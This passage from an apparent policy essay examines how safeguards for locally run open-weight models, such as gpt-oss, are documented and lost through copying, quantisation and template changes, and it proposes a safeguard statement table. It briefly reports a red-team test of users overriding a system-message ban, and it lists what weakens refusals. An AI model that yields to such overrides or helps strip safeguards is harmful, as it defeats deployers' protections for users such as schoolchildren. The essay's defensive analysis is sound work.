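The second figure probably overstates how many cards contain useful safety information, because it seems to depend on a keyword search. The keywords for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers include any word that begins with "capabilit", so OpenAI's remark about gpt-oss's "native capabilities for function calling" would count. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often consist of general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may produce harmful content, with no description of any testing.

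A model's download count explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety keywords its model card contained. Who made the model mattered more, and cards from Meta and Google contained more of the keywords than cards from Alibaba. Developers who trust popular models may be right that more people have examined them, but they can't assume that those models are better documented.

### What the deployer has to add

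OpenAI is unusually specific about what gpt-oss lacks. It warns that some developers will need extra safeguards, and it tells developers not to show users the model's written reasoning without filtering or summarising it first. OpenAI put no training pressure on that reasoning so that developers could monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. As a result, it can include false statements and language that breaks OpenAI's safety policies.

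OpenAI warns that a system message may protect gpt-oss less well than it protects o4-mini, a hosted model from the same year. In one test, a user tried to make the model write "access granted", which the system message forbade. The attempt failed 92% of the time with o4-mini, 78% with gpt-oss-120b and 64% with gpt-oss-20b, the version most likely to fit on a home computer. A system message that works on a hosted model could therefore give less protection when someone moves it unchanged to a local one.

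Chae and colleagues compare Meta's use policy for Llama with Google's for Gemma. Both prohibit illegal, harmful and deceptive uses. Meta can terminate the licence of someone who breaks the rules, and Google can restrict their use of the model. None of the rules compared requires a deployer to install a filter, so a deployer could follow them all and still run the model without one.

A use policy could give the impression that a safeguard exists, but no part of a local system enforces it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes despite a ban in the licence. Many users won't see a policy at all. Chae and colleagues counted one for only 106 of the 500 models in their sample. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, and Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen but doesn't mention it in the model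 cards. Most of these models have the Apache 2.0 licence, which is so permissive that Chae and colleagues doubt a separate policy can restrict anyone.

### Do warnings survive copying?

In the model card on Hugging Face's *gpt-oss-20b* page, OpenAI says that the model's visible reasoning helps with debugging and leads to "increased trust in outputs", but that it is "not intended to be shown to end users". Ollama, where many people get the model, includes the sentence about trust on its own gpt-oss page but omits the warning. It also doesn't mention extra safeguards there.

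Unsloth, which publishes quantised models, repeats OpenAI's text, including the warning, on Hugging Face's *unsloth/gpt-oss-20b-GGUF* page. A member of the public who uploaded a copy to Ollama's library also repeats it. The official Ollama page therefore gives users less of OpenAI's advice than this unofficial upload does.

Ollama may have seen no need for the warning because the person who runs a model at home is often its only user. But a contractor building a homework helper for a school could download the model from the same page and show its unfiltered reasoning to children.

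When publishers release a modified copy of a model, they should copy the warnings from the original model card in full and say which file each test result came from. A warning that a filter is missing remains true until someone adds one. Test results can mislead when applied to a different file, because if a publisher quantises a model and repeats the original's refusal scores, readers may think that someone tested the quantised copy.

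The gpt-oss files differ less than usual. OpenAI did the later stages of training with most of the weights already at about 4 bits, and Ollama runs them in that format without compressing them again. Ollama also worked with OpenAI to check that its version performed as well as the original. But that check measured quality, and Kadadekar's results show that a copy can refuse less often while its quality scores stay the same.

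### Names that promise too much

The word "safe" in safetensors refers to loading a file, not to what the model will write. Hugging Face's *Safetensors* documentation describes it as a format for storing tensors, the arrays of numbers that make up a model's weights, "safely (as opposed to pickle)". Pickle is an older Python format that can contain commands as well as numbers, and the computer runs those commands when it loads the file. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) shows a model file with an added command that would delete everything on the user's computer.

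A safetensors file has a short header that lists the names and types of the arrays, followed by the numbers themselves. The format has no place for a command. EleutherAI, a research group that helped commission an outside audit, reports in *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* that the auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code.

Whether a model will explain how to make a bomb depends on its weights, which the safetensors format stores unchanged. A publisher can train a model to answer every harmful request and save it as safetensors. Converting a dangerous pickle file to safetensors removes any hidden command but does not change the model's behaviour.

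Casey and colleagues studied how safetensors spread among 1,032 collections of model files on Hugging Face that were older than the format and still active in 2024. Owners had added safetensors files 418 times, and in 95.7% of these cases they accepted a conversion proposed by Hugging Face's automatic tool. Of those who converted, 98.7% kept the old files too, so a page that offers safetensors may also offer a file that can run code.

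The researchers didn't ask whether people confuse a safe file with a well-behaved model, so these numbers aren't evidence that they do. One developer they quote cared little about safety in either sense and valued the format because it loads faster. The developer in Gao and colleagues' study who expected safetensors to reduce "adversarial attacks" comes closest to this confusion, but may have meant only attacks through the file.

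The name gpt-oss-safeguard could also mislead people into thinking the model is a safer edition of gpt-oss. It is a guard model, which OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* recommends using to classify content against a policy that the developer supplies. Ollama's page for it includes commands to launch OpenClaw and several coding agents with gpt-oss-safeguard as their model. Ollama may add such commands to many pages automatically, but someone who copied one could believe they had added a safeguard when they had only changed which model ran the agent.

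A more specific label would help in both cases. "This file can't run code" and "classifies text for another program" are much harder to misunderstand than "safe" and "safeguard". Putting the base model's name first would also have helped with the small models that people mistook for DeepSeek-R1.

### Design options and their costs

Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card for open-weight models. The card records which other models influenced the model, how the developer trained it to refuse, and how it responded to direct requests, role-play and gradual escalation, along with the number of test prompts and who judged the replies. It also includes a notice that the results apply only to that release and that anyone who modifies the model must update or replace the card.

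The proposed card would be a great improvement on a general disclaimer, but it has dozens of boxes to fill in. It also covers the model more thoroughly than the system around it. It has no entry for a default system prompt like the one IBM put in Granite's chat template, so a developer could complete the card and still not know that writing their own prompt would remove a safety instruction.

Software could give that warning when it matters. A runtime could compare the developer's prompt with the template and report that the default instruction no longer applies. It couldn't detect that new weights refuse less often, since that takes hundreds of test requests, but it could calculate a fingerprint of the weights file, a short code that changes if the file does, and report that nobody has published tests for that version. Chae and colleagues suggest machine-readable records and cryptographic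 signatures for model cards, which would make this check easier.

Almost everyone who runs models locally replaces parts often, and people will stop reading a warning that appears with every replacement. A runtime should therefore warn only when the old part contained a known safeguard or the new one has no tests.

Secure defaults protect users who don't read documentation. According to EleutherAI, Hugging Face's main software library loads a safetensors file rather than a pickle file if the safetensors software is installed. This protects users who have never heard of either format, including on the many model pages where owners kept both.

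Sample commands can undo this kind of protection, which matters most on a rented server. On Hugging Face's *ggml-org/gpt-oss-20b-GGUF* page, one command starts a program called Unsloth Studio at 0.0.0.0, which opens it to other devices. The next step is to open the program in a browser on the same computer, which requires only the local address. The page for Unsloth's copy of the model has a similar command for another runtime.

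A secure default inconveniences people who want to connect from another device. It also protects users without their noticing, so they may not learn which program protected them and may expect the same protection from the next one they install.

Bundling a guard model with the main one would give more people a content filter, but it takes memory and time. The gpt-oss-20b file is 12.8 gibibytes, so a 16-gigabyte graphics card that can hold it couldn't also hold a guard of the same size. Smaller guards need less memory and time. Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety* reports OpenAI's caution that its guard can be slow and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can outperform it.

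A bundled guard could also create a new misunderstanding if users credit its refusals to the model's weights. The program could prevent this by showing which part acted, with a message such as "The content filter blocked this reply" or "The model declined". Users would then know what they would lose by switching the filter off. But a pupil trying to get round the school's safeguards would also learn which one to target.

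Zhou and colleagues built a more detailed record for operators into their system. Each time a check makes a decision, even to allow a request, the system logs the check, the rule it applied, the evidence it used and the result. Operators can use this log to see which safeguards the system relies on most. The log may contain private conversations, so operators have to protect it.

Their experiments also show why a list of installed safeguards is not enough. The check on finished replies made the right decision 96.0% of the time when it could compare a reply with the documents the system had looked up, but only 69.5% of the time when the researchers withheld those documents. The list would be the same in both cases, because the check was still installed and running.

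Permissions enforced outside the model are the easiest safeguard to describe accurately. "This agent can read email but cannot delete it" stays true whichever model the user loads, as long as the email service enforces it. No one can guarantee the same of a trained refusal. Setting up a separate login for the agent with these limited permissions takes some work, though.

### An example of a safeguard statement

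Much of this information would fit in a short table on the download page. The example below describes an invented model, Inkwell-8B. A hobbyist made it by fine-tuning a company's chat model to write fiction, and someone else then quantised it to 4 bits.

| Part | What is present | Who tested it | What would remove or weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | Trained refusals | The company: refused 180 of 200 harmful requests | Further training |
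| Fine-tuned weights | Weaker refusals | The hobbyist: refused 150 of the same 200 | More training, or merging with another model |
| 4-bit copy (this download) | Unknown | Nobody | Compressing it further |
| Chat template | A default safety instruction | Nobody | Writing your own system prompt |
| Content filter | None included | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Tool permissions | None included; your application sets them | Not applicable | Not applicable |
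| Network access | None included; your runtime sets it | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Below the table, the publisher would add the date, the file's fingerprint and the test conditions, for example that both used the same sampling settings and no system prompt. A fuller version would also give the share of harmless requests that the model refused.

The contractor choosing a model for the school can learn from this that fine-tuning reduced the refusal rate from 90% to 75%. With 200 requests, the margins of error are about 4 and 6 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the fall. Nobody has tested the file the school would run. It might refuse about as often as the fine-tuned version, since Q4_K_M copies usually do, but the table doesn't give the exact format. The download also has no filter, although the company's website does.

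"None" and "unknown" call for different responses. The contractor has to find a filter if there is none, but has to test the 4-bit copy if nobody knows how often it refuses. The test may show that nothing more is needed.

No single person could fill in the whole table. The company supplies the first row, the hobbyist adds the second, and whoever quantised the model adds the third. The contractor can then complete the rows for the filter, the tools and the network before giving the statement to the school. Many hobbyists won't make the effort to test 200 requests and judge the replies, but writing "nobody" takes a few seconds and is still useful.

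### Would people read it, and would it help?

A statement like this may not change what people believe. Chae and colleagues cite work by Ben-Shahar and Schneider showing that compulsory disclosures, such as nutrition labels and privacy notices, often fail to inform people and can crowd out more useful information. They reply that model cards have a more expert audience. This argument is fair for a company's engineers but less convincing for people running models at home, some of whom skip the documentation and ask on Discord what a model does.

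The safetensors study gives some evidence of how model owners respond to a safety suggestion. Hugging Face's tool sent 43,596 proposals to convert files to the safer format. Owners accepted 13.9%, and 83.5% were still open when the researchers checked. Acceptance rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024.

This doesn't prove that most owners rejected the advice. Anyone can ask the tool to convert someone else's public model, so many proposals probably went to people who no longer maintained their files. Some owners also had good reasons to hesitate, and people learn to ignore warnings or suggestions that are sometimes wrong. In the few proposals with a real discussion, people reported that converted files crashed or performed worse, and one said that the converted file behaved like the original model instead of the fine-tuned one.

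A statement could also reassure people too much. Readers might take "Tested by the hobbyist" as an endorsement even when the result is poor. Chae and colleagues discuss "safetywashing", in which an organisation publishes information that makes it look safe without making its product safer. Han and Takahashi's results show how this could happen without bad intent, since the fine-tune that lost the most safety in their main comparison had a safety note on its card.

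Chae and colleagues leave controlled experiments on developers' responses for future work. Researchers could, for example, randomly assign people to receive the same model with either an ordinary model card or a safeguard statement, then compare how well the two groups predict what the system will refuse after someone changes a part.

The researcher should score each part separately, because an average can hide false reassurance. Suppose 50% of people with the ordinary card are right about the filter and 60% are right about the weights. With the statement, 80% are right about the filter, but only 40% are right about the weights, because more of them overestimate the refusals. The average rises from 55% to 60%, even though the statement has made people worse at judging the weights, the part this download depends on most.

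### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. According to Chae and colleagues, Article 53 requires makers of these models to give documentation to companies that build the models into their own systems. Makers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt if they publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a systemic risk, which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

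Most models that fit on a home computer took far less computation to train, so the Act probably doesn't require the makers of openly licensed ones to tell developers which safeguards are missing. A voluntary code of practice goes further. Özcan and colleagues explain that it encourages makers of open-weight models to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and telling downstream users about risks, because models are so hard to monitor after release.

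The exemption may also discourage makers from putting use restrictions in their licences, which Chae and colleagues want them to do. A licence with such restrictions may not count as free and open-source, so a maker who used one could have to produce documentation that a competitor with an unrestricted licence could legally leave out.

### Does showing the safeguards take away control?

People who run models locally because they want control may distrust any effort to add or advertise safeguards. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Local AI Governance*, argues that the restrictions in hosted services are often too broad and block legitimate uses, including education and political organising. A guard model that users couldn't switch off would bring the same problem to their own computers.

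A safeguard statement doesn't restrict anyone, because it doesn't change the system. A novelist who wants fewer refusals could use the Inkwell table to find the default safety instruction and replace it, while the school's contractor could use it to decide what to add. The last column shows how to weaken the safeguards, but only in general terms, and anyone who wants a model without refusals can already choose from thousands on Hugging Face.

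Disclosure could still lead to restrictions if platforms act on it. Chae and colleagues also suggest that platforms make people acknowledge safety information before a download, give well-governed models badges and more prominent positions, and remove models that are repeatedly linked to misuse. A model whose hobbyist developer honestly wrote "nobody has tested this" might then appear below one with a vague reassurance. To get accurate statements, platforms would have to accept "untested" as an answer without penalising people for giving it.
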